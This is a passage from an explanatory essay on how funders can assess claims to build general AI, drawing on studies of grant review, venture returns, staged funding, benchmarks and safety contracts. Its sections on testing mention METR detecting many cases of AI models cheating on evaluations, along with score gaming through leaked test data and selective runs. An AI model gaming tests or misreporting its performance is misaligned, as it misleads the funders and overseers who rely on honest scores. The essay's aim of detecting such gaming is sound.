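Later studies mostly reached similar conclusions. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found that the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates. They measured risk in four ways, including how far scientists had moved from their earlier work, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. A study of the European Research Council, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), found a penalty for novelty even among applicants with excellent publications. Unsuccessful applicants then did less work that was highly novel, perhaps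 because they had learned that it was not rewarded. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024), which has the rare advantage of including refused applications, is an exception, as it found no statistical link between a proposal's novelty and its chance of a grant.

The way agencies combine scores may be partly to blame. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that agencies usually take a simple average, while novel ideas tend to divide reviewers. If three reviewers give a cautious proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and a novel one 5, 5 and 1, the cautious one wins with an average of 4 to 3.7. An agency that looked for strong support from some reviewers would choose the novel one.

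### Letting programme managers decide

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, collects outside reviews but lets its programme directors ignore them. The directors are technical experts who usually stay for three years. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and the 165 projects that had finished. They found that 55 per cent of the finished projects would not have been funded if each programme had chosen the same number of proposals strictly by average review score.

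Directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, even if another disliked them. They also chose proposals that reviewers called "creative" more often than the scores would predict. The projects with low average scores did about as well as the others in publications, patent applications and commercial progress, such as attracting private money.

This is limited evidence for the directors' judgement. The low scorers were 3 percentage points more likely to make commercial progress, but the margin of error was about 17 points either way, so a large difference in either direction is possible. The projects also had at most six years to make progress, and nobody could observe what the rejected high scorers would have done with funding. The safest conclusion is that expert staff can overrule a panel without doing obvious harm. Kearney discloses that he invests for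 a firm that supports some of the companies ARPA-E funded.

ARPA-E's directors can also end a project early. Each quarter they compare its progress with agreed milestones, much as Heilmeier's last question requires, and rate it green, yellow or red. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that a project rated red in one quarter had a 66 per cent chance of being rated red again in the next. Even so, the agency ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 per cent, mostly because they had missed milestones. On average, projects got an extra $200,000 and six more months.

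At least 45 per cent of the projects had a milestone added or removed. Changing milestones is sensible in research, where teams learn as they go, but it makes it hard to judge afterwards whether a team kept its original promise. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance, and that the projects staff cut back were less likely to produce early results. This may be because staff identified the weak projects or because the cuts weakened them.

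DARPA's managers have similar freedom. In a preliminary draft, *DARPA’s Role in Financing Innovation*, Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025) examined the agency's payments from 2012 to 2019. Organisations where a manager had once worked or studied produced more patents, and more heavily cited ones, than other recipients. This remained true after adjusting for each organisation's earlier patents and DARPA funding. They infer that managers had useful private knowledge of these groups, which would partly justify Licklider's habit of funding people he knew. But the connected organisations received at least $15.9 million each on average, and the others at most $4.6 million, so some of the extra patents may be due to the extra money.

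### Venture investors

Venture capital firms have a strong financial reason to judge well. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, obtained the records of one successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion in a decade. Its partners had scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual return was 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the scores account for:

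0.1² = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

The partners' scores explained about as little as the NIH's did, and they have the same limitation. The average venture firm considers about 200 companies and invests in four, according to a survey that Lyonnet and Stern (2025) cite. The scores can show how well the partners ranked the few companies they chose, but not whether they were right to refuse the rest. The result for the partners' scores also comes from a single firm.

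In *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015) studied a free service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that matches would-be founders with experienced mentors. Between 2005 and 2012, the mentors read short summaries of 652 ventures, without meeting the founders, and said which ventures they wanted to help. The mentors' opinions had little chance to bring about the results they predicted, because founders never learned how many mentors had volunteered, and even the popular ventures started with only two to four.

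About 22 per cent of the ventures eventually had regular sales. A venture that attracted clearly more interest from mentors than average (one standard deviation more) had about a 26 per cent chance of doing so. The difference came from fields that depend on research, such as medical devices and energy. For consumer websites and business software, the mentors' interest did not predict regular sales. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 of these high-growth ventures and 251 experts, and finds the same difference between fields.

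A laboratory that aims to build general AI is hard to classify under this scheme because it depends on research but sells software. Scott and colleagues also found that much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. These mentors far outnumbered those with more experience, so pooling many opinions may matter more than finding the right specialist.

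Most investors would want to meet a venture's founders before judging it. When Paul Gompers and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists for a 2020 paper, 47 per cent called the management team the most important factor in choosing a company, and 37 per cent named a business factor, such as the product or market. In an experiment by Shai Bernstein and colleagues, early-stage investors responded more strongly to facts about the founding team than to evidence of sales or users.

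It is less clear that investors are right to put the team ahead of the idea. A 2009 study by Steven Kaplan and colleagues traced 50 companies from business plan to stock market listing. The main line of business seldom changed, but many of the managers did. That suggests the idea matters more than the team, but the study included only companies that did well enough to list their shares. A comparison with failed companies might have shown that bad teams had ruined good ideas. Backers of the newest AI laboratories have relied heavily on the founders' reputations, and these studies don't show whether that is wise.

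### Why investors can afford so many failures

Kerr and colleagues also examined American start-ups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 per cent ended at a loss. Only 6 per cent returned more than five times the investment, but those few produced about half of all the money returned. (Some sale prices were missing, so the totals are partly estimates.)

A made-up fund with the same pattern shows what follows. It puts $1 million into each of 100 companies.

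| Companies | Each returns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 55 failures | $0.2 million | $11 million |
| 39 modest successes | $2 million | $78 million |
| 6 big winners | $15 million | $90 million |

The fund turned $100 million into $179 million, although more than half its companies failed. Without the six winners, it would have got back only $89 million of the $94 million it invested in the others. A manager who refused every company with an implausible promise might have avoided many of the failures, but missing the winners would have cost far more.

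Winners can be hard to recognise, as Google was in 1999. Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated internet search when two venture firms, Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins, each invested $12.5 million in Google. By 2005 Sequoia's share was worth more than $4 billion. A partner at another firm, Bessemer, is said to have asked how to leave a friend's house without going near the garage where Google's founders were working. Sequoia could have lost at most $12.5 million, while Bessemer missed a gain of billions, so investors have good reason to worry more about turning down a company that succeeds than about funding one that fails.

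They can reduce the cost of failure by paying for a test first. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000. It is a bad investment, because it loses $10 on average. Now suppose a test has a 10 per cent chance of a good result, after which the chance of success rises to 10 per cent. The project would then be worth

0.1 × $10,000 − $110 = $890,

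and because the good result comes up only one time in ten, the test is worth paying for if it costs less than $89. The investor expects it to fail nine times out of ten.

This reasoning applies only to funders that own part of the winners. A government agency that makes grants gets no shares, so a great success does not refill its budget, although it may help persuade politicians to keep funding the agency. DARPA's supporters, for example, still cite its early work on the internet.

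### Predictions by AI models

Researchers have begun to ask whether AI can judge companies better than people can. Lyonnet and Stern trained a machine-learning model on French records of new companies, including many without venture money. They found that investors had backed some companies that predictably did badly and passed over others that predictably did well. The investors gave too much weight to traits that were common among successful founders, such as an elite education and a Paris address.

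In 2025 researchers from the investment firm Vela and the University of Oxford published VCBench, a test with 9,000 anonymous profiles of founders. Language models had to pick the founders whose companies became very successful. Founders picked by one model, DeepSeek-V3, succeeded more than six times as often as those chosen at random. The researchers estimate that leading venture firms do about 2.9 times better than the market. But those firms had to choose before anyone knew the outcome, and then persuade the founders to take their money. A model may also have recognised some of the anonymous founders from its training data.

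Another 2025 experiment is closer to the work of an AI laboratory. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues showed language models pairs of research ideas and asked which had worked better. On ideas about language processing, a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 that could look up papers was right 64 per cent of the time, while human experts scored 49 per cent, about chance. The system reached 77 per cent on the full set of published ideas, but only 64 per cent on unpublished ones, which are what a funder sees. Models without special training did no better than chance, though such models have improved much since.

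These were small choices between methods that someone could test within months. A model that makes such choices well might help a funder judge the next step in a research plan, but it has no successful plans for general AI to learn from.

### Claims with no successful precedent

Human judges also have no past successes to learn from when they assess general AI projects, since on any strict definition nobody has yet built general AI. A reviewer of medical grants has seen similar projects do well and badly, and can learn from both, so the findings carry over unevenly.

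| Finding | How far it applies to general AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Panels can probably weed out weak proposals | Fairly well | Muddled plans and unrealistic budgets look much the same in any field |
| Scores barely rank the best proposals | Fully, and the true position may be worse | Reviewers have no past successes to compare with |
| Reviewers mark down very novel work | Mainly to unusual methods | The goal itself is now popular with funders |
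| Managers can overrule panels without obvious harm | To steps towards general AI | ARPA-E's projects were short and had milestones |
| Mentors can pick out promising science-based ventures | Weakly | A laboratory can sell products without building general AI |
| A few winners can pay for many failures | Fully, for investors who can sell their shares | The return depends on the price of the shares |
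| AI models can beat human judges | To small technical choices | They need past results to learn from |

Without a precedent, it is also impossible to tell sceptics who judge each claim on its merits from those who reject every claim. Microsoft's experts, who knew the field, were right in 2017 to doubt that OpenAI was close to general AI, but someone who had never heard of OpenAI and rejected all such claims on principle would also have been right.

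## How a funder can check a claim to general AI

Nobody has tested a complete procedure for judging claims to general AI, but many of the cases since 1955 went wrong where a fairly simple check would have helped. A funder can make most of these checks without being an expert, though it needs outsiders to do the testing.

### Write down the claim

The funder should begin by turning the pitch into statements, each with a date, that somebody could later mark true or false. Some claims can't be turned into such statements. In its 2023 slides, Anthropic promised a model ten times as capable as the best at the time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale like Celsius, where each extra unit always means the same increase. If he is right, asking for more detail would not have made "ten times" testable. An investor would have done better to ask for a different claim,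 such as the share of a fixed set of programming jobs that the model would complete by October 2024.

The agreement also has to define "general AI". Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, used the term for an AI that is "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judged that Claude Fable 5.2 almost met this definition. He acknowledged that it leaves out most actual jobs. By his standard, a team seeking money to build general AI is offering something Anthropic nearly sells already, whereas OpenAI's charter sets a considerably higher standard. The definition therefore has to name the tasks, the people to compare the machine with, and the pass mark.

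The written claim should also state the conditions it depends on. Goertzel's dates for Novamente depended on "proper funding" that never came, so nobody could hold him to them. A funder can avoid this problem by specifying the sum in the claim and counting the years from the day it pays.

### Choose a starting probability

The seven dated promises since 1955 suggest a base rate of success of roughly 6 to 11 per cent, depending on the formula, but other reference classes give very different answers. A funder is safer working out two or three base rates and keeping the whole range. The funder should also choose the classes before meeting the founders, because the founders will have a good explanation of why the old failures don't apply to them. A team's own past forecasts make a useful class. For example, anyone who read Goertzel's $80 million proposal in 2013 could have found that his earlier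 company, Webmind, had scheduled human-level intelligence for mid-2002.

It is much more likely that somebody will succeed than that a particular team will. DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in 2024, assesses companies that hope to build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computations are worth more than they cost. DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Expands Quest to Separate Hype From Reality* (2026) quotes the programme's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, who says it "remains unclear exactly which team or teams" that will be.

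### Look for evidence that a false claim would not produce

Founders naturally show a funder evidence that fits their claim. The funder should ask how often it would see the same evidence if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it changes the odds by simple multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

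Evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 if it is equally likely whether a claim is true or false, and it should not change a funder's confidence in the claim. Webmind's 750,000 lines of code, Cyc's million facts and Discovery Loop's 5,000 automated loops all have ratios close to 1, because a project with an unworkable design can produce just as many. DeepMind's Atari program was much better evidence, because it would probably have kept losing at Pong if its method had been bad at learning from raw experience. But its success was strong evidence only that the method could learn games. Many methods that can learn games may never lead to general AI, so the ratio for the claim that this one would was lower, and nobody knew how much lower.

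The ratio can also be less than 1, as it probably was for the newspaper advertisement that Verses bought instead of demonstrating a product. Such evidence should lower an investor's estimate.

### Have outsiders run tests the team has not seen

ARPA and its speech researchers did not settle the details of HARPY's test in advance, and they argued about the result afterwards. Investors in the shopping app Nate did not know that people in the Philippines were doing the software's work. An outside tester can guard against both problems by agreeing the scoring in writing, choosing tasks the team has not seen, and running the system on computers the team can't reach during the test.

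METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, works in a similar way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first adjust their set-up on a small group of practice tasks, then run the system six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Software and staff search the results for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR publishes a score. This usually takes at least one or two weeks, which is not long when negotiating a large investment. Webmind, for example, spent eight months negotiating with one investor, who then withdrew.

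Testers also need information that only the team has. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI when testing GPT-5 before release. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. A funder should ask for this sort of access before it pays, when the team has most reason to agree.

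Several new laboratories claim that their AI speeds up their own research, and a funder could check that with an experiment. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of

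8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8 times.

An investor in Discovery Loop could test its claim of at least tenfold productivity by comparing the company's private system with a public model. The investor should choose the tasks, and would need several because one programming task is a narrow sample of research.

### Record a probability

Kevin Scott of Microsoft was "highly skeptical" in 2017 that OpenAI was about to make a breakthrough. He was right, but nobody can score his forecast, because "highly skeptical" could mean a 1 per cent chance or a 20 per cent chance. Everyone who assesses a claim should write down the probability that it will come true by a specific date, before hearing what their colleagues think. The funder should keep every estimate, because an average can hide a sharp disagreement.

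People can learn quite quickly from forecasts they write down. A METR researcher published predictions about AI on 14 January 2026, when the best model METR had measured succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person around five hours. Only weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher admitted that the forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Without the written figures, the researcher could easily have misremembered expecting the progress.

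### Pay in stages

Staged funding means paying in parts and releasing each part only when the team has shown an agreed result. DARPA's quantum programme has three stages:

| Stage | What the company must do | Most it can receive |
|---|---|---|
| A | Describe a machine that it could plausibly build | $1 million |
| B | Plan the research, identify the risks, and say which prototypes would reduce them | $15 million |
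| C | Work with the government to check that the design can be built and would work | $300 million |

According to DARPA (2025), companies in the first group entered by submitting written abstracts and then giving daylong presentations to American quantum experts. By the time a company reaches the last stage, it has received at most $16 million of a possible $316 million, or about 5 per cent. By October 2026 two companies were in stage A, seven in stage B and six in stage C. The companies are not competing for a single prize, and DARPA is prepared to find that none of them can do it.

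It is too early to know whether this programme picks the right companies. It also has an advantage over a funder of general AI, because people can agree fairly easily on whether a computer's output is worth more than it costs. Still, the European Commission could have used a similar approach in 2013. If it had held back most of the Human Brain Project's money until outsiders had approved a working part of the simulation, it would probably have discovered the overclaiming after spending less.

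Paying in instalments is not enough to check a claim to general AI. The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relays a report that SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to pay OpenAI $30 billion in three instalments over a year. The report mentions no result OpenAI had to show between payments. Amazon attached conditions to $35 billion of its money, but the public ones are commercial. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* adds that the commitment ends if the companies' collaboration agreement ends. Neither a share listing nor a collaboration would show an investor that OpenAI is close to general AI.

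When the money runs out or the date passes, the funder should score the claim as originally worded. Lenat could say in 2016 that Cyc was done because he had changed what "done" meant. Staff may have good reasons to amend a milestone, as they did in nearly half of ARPA-E's projects, but they should keep the old version and score both. Foundations and agencies could also publish the scores, so that the next funder has a better reference class for judging a new claim than the seven famous failures available now.

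### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A team wants $500 million to build general AI, and the funder thinks it has a 4 per cent chance. Call a project sound if it would succeed once it had all the money. If the funder pays everything at once and gets nothing back from a failure, it breaks even when success is worth

$500 million / 0.04 = $12.5 billion.

Suppose the funder instead pays the first $50 million for a test that 80 per cent of sound projects and 20 per cent of unsound ones would pass. It pays the other $450 million only after a pass. Of 1,000 such projects, 40 are sound and 960 are not. The test passes 32 of the sound ones and 192 of the others, so the chance that a project which passes is sound is

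32 / (32 + 192) ≈ 14 per cent.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The test is four times as likely to pass a sound project as an unsound one, so a pass improves the odds that a project is sound from 1:24 to 1:6.

Only 22.4 per cent of projects pass, so expected spending falls to

$50 million + 0.224 × $450 million ≈ $151 million.

The chance of ending with a success is now 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2 per cent, and the funder breaks even when success is worth

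$151 million / 0.032 ≈ $4.7 billion.

This saving comes with the loss of 8 of the 40 sound projects. If success is worth more than about $43.7 billion, the average value of the lost successes exceeds the money saved, and the funder does better to pay at once. An investor who thinks success would be worth $1 trillion would give up an average of about $7.7 billion per project by insisting on the test. This is a respectable reason for skipping the test, although the $1 trillion estimate usually comes from the founders.

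It also assumes that the investor can afford every project it likes. A fund with $5 billion could pay for ten teams in full and expect 0.4 successes. With the test, it could start funding about 33 teams and expect 1.06 successes. If there are enough comparable teams, staging is the better choice however much a success is worth.

Failed projects usually leave something behind, such as software, patents or trained staff. Suppose these results are worth $200 million to the funder if a fully funded project fails, and $20 million if the project stops after the test.

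| | Pay at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spending | $500 million | $151 million |
| Chance of success | 4% | 3.2% |
| Break-even value of success | $12.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| The same, counting partial results | $7.7 billion | $3.0 billion |

Partial results make both plans more attractive, but they help paying at once more because that plan funds more failed projects to the end. Paying at once is now better when success is worth more than about $26.4 billion. If a failure left results worth the full $500 million, the funder would get its money back either way and would hardly need to judge the claim about general AI. Microsoft was closer to that position in 2019 than a donor with no cloud business could have been.

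### What today's tests can tell a funder

Nobody knows how often sound and unsound projects pass these tests, because no project has yet built general AI by a strict definition. Current tests can still help a funder judge whether a team has made progress towards it.

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, puts a system into small turn-based games without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave both of those models less than 1 per cent, but the leaders have since almost completed the test. These scores, from ARC Prize's *Results*, include an earlier test of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-2:

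| Laboratory and model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Reflection, Beam 1.0 | 23.5% | No score listed |

A system that scores low because it can't work out an unfamiliar game is clearly not general AI, although the Inkling model in the table is a small one. A high score proves much less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explicitly does not call that model general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

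METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its staff find out how long skilled people take to do each of a set of software tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Founders like to show such numbers growing, but the same proportional growth can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

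The figures are also imprecise for the best models, which solve nearly all the tasks. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could raise or lower a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

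Tests of judgement may be more relevant to general AI. METR added some in November 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI tests. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

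A funder can also use its own work as a test. Epoch AI gave six models 11 of the jobs its staff do, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, and marked them by the standards it applies to people. The best two scored 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November Epoch tried again with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither met the standard for an employee, according to a follow-up article by Hong (2026). A foundation could do much the same with old grant applications and internal reports that it has never published. It already knows what good work on them looks like, and no laboratory can have trained a model on them.

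### How teams can game the tests

The simplest way to inflate a test score is to train the model on the answers, which sometimes happens by accident. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* warned that material from this popular programming test was leaking into models' training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited that test, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks rejected correct programs, and others accepted incomplete ones. The best models had scored 80.3 per cent, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks.

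Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch reviewed eight other tests and could verify only one. It found three flawed and did not have enough information to judge the other four.

A team can also choose the conditions of a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Both scores are genuine, and ARC Prize publishes both. A founder pitching to a funder might mention only the higher score, or might run a test ten times and show only the best run. The funder should fix the set-up and the number of runs before testing starts.

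Gaming makes the test much less valuable. In the worked example, suppose unsound teams learn to train for the test and 60 per cent of them pass instead of 20. A pass then raises the chance of success from 4 per cent to only about 5, and the break-even value goes back up to $10.1 billion.

Even an honest score can overstate how useful a system is. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from test scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Tasks that nobody could have completed may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on jobs set by its employees than on METR's original tasks, so a funder should expect at least part of the gap to be real.

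### Objections

Founders with several offers can refuse these checks. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion when it was about three months old, and an investor who had asked for a long examination might have lost its place. This is the most serious practical objection to the checks, and it gets worse if the best teams are the most likely to refuse. Suppose half the sound projects in the worked example went to other funders and none of the unsound ones did. Of every 1,000 projects, 16 sound and 192 unsound ones would then pass, and a pass would raise the chance of success to only about 8 per cent.

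A company is less likely to refuse a test if the investor pays for it, finishes it within weeks, and agrees in advance on the share price it will pay if the company passes. The investor can also write down the claim, work out a base rate, record a probability and score the result without anyone's permission. Very large investors have more power. Amazon, for example, made 70 per cent of its money conditional.

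Researchers object, with some justification, that milestones distort research. Critics thought that DARPA's annual speech tests made everybody try the same few methods, and a funder who had paid Lenat for each fact entered into Cyc would have got a worse system. A funder can reduce the harm by choosing a result that the team's own plan already requires and leaving the method to the team. Very early work may have no sensible milestone, in which case a small grant with no test attached is better, as it was for Dartmouth.

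The hardest objection to answer is that successes are rare and tend to look strange beforehand. A prominent researcher dismissed Hassabis's approach as nonsense. A test of OpenAI in 2017 would probably have been about Dota and missed the language models that mattered most. People write tests for what they expect to see, so the 80 per cent in the example may be too generous for unusual projects. The best a funder can do is make the first payment small and ask for very little evidence in return. Founders Fund did this with its $2.3 million for DeepMind, but lost patience three years later and withdrew the next $10 million.

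### What to require if the claim is true

Most due diligence protects a funder against false claims. A working general AI could do far more damage than a false claim, and the break-even figures above leave this out because they count only the funder's gains. If one success in ten caused $100 billion of harm to other people, the average harm would be $10 billion per success. A government using the staged plan would then need success to be worth $14.7 billion, instead of $4.7 billion, to break even. ARPA-H (2024), a US health research agency modelled on DARPA, has added questions about access and misuse to Heilmeier's eight, and any funder of general AI could reasonably do the same.

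Three American states have passed laws that require some safety work, though only California's is fully in force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. A law that Illinois passed in July 2026 is the first to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

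These laws won't cover every laboratory seeking funding. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised $8 billion but sells nothing, so that law wouldn't cover it even if it built what it promised. Investors in companies like this have to write the same duties into their contracts.

The contract should require a safety plan before the expensive stages begin. The plan should state which dangerous abilities the team will test for, which results would make the team stop, and who can order it to stop. Outside evaluators should then test each major model before the team uses it widely, including inside the company. The funder should release the next payment only after the evaluators have reported. An investor profits if the tests go well, so it should not choose the evaluators alone.

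Evaluators also need the right to report everything to the funder. In November 2026 METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the public version of the assessment. A company may have good reasons to keep such details from its rivals, but those reasons apply much less to a funder that has signed a confidentiality agreement.

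The contract terms on who controls the result need the most careful drafting. Musk gave OpenAI at least $38 million without a written agreement about who would own or run what it built, and he could not enforce one later. Microsoft negotiated an AGI clause, but it covered who could use and profit from general AI, not whether the AI was safe to use. A better contract would name the people who may decide to release the system, say who may hold copies of it, and bind any later owner. Amazon and Microsoft took over much of Adept and Inflection by hiring their staff and licensing their technology, without buying either company, so a clause that applied only to a sale would not have covered either deal.
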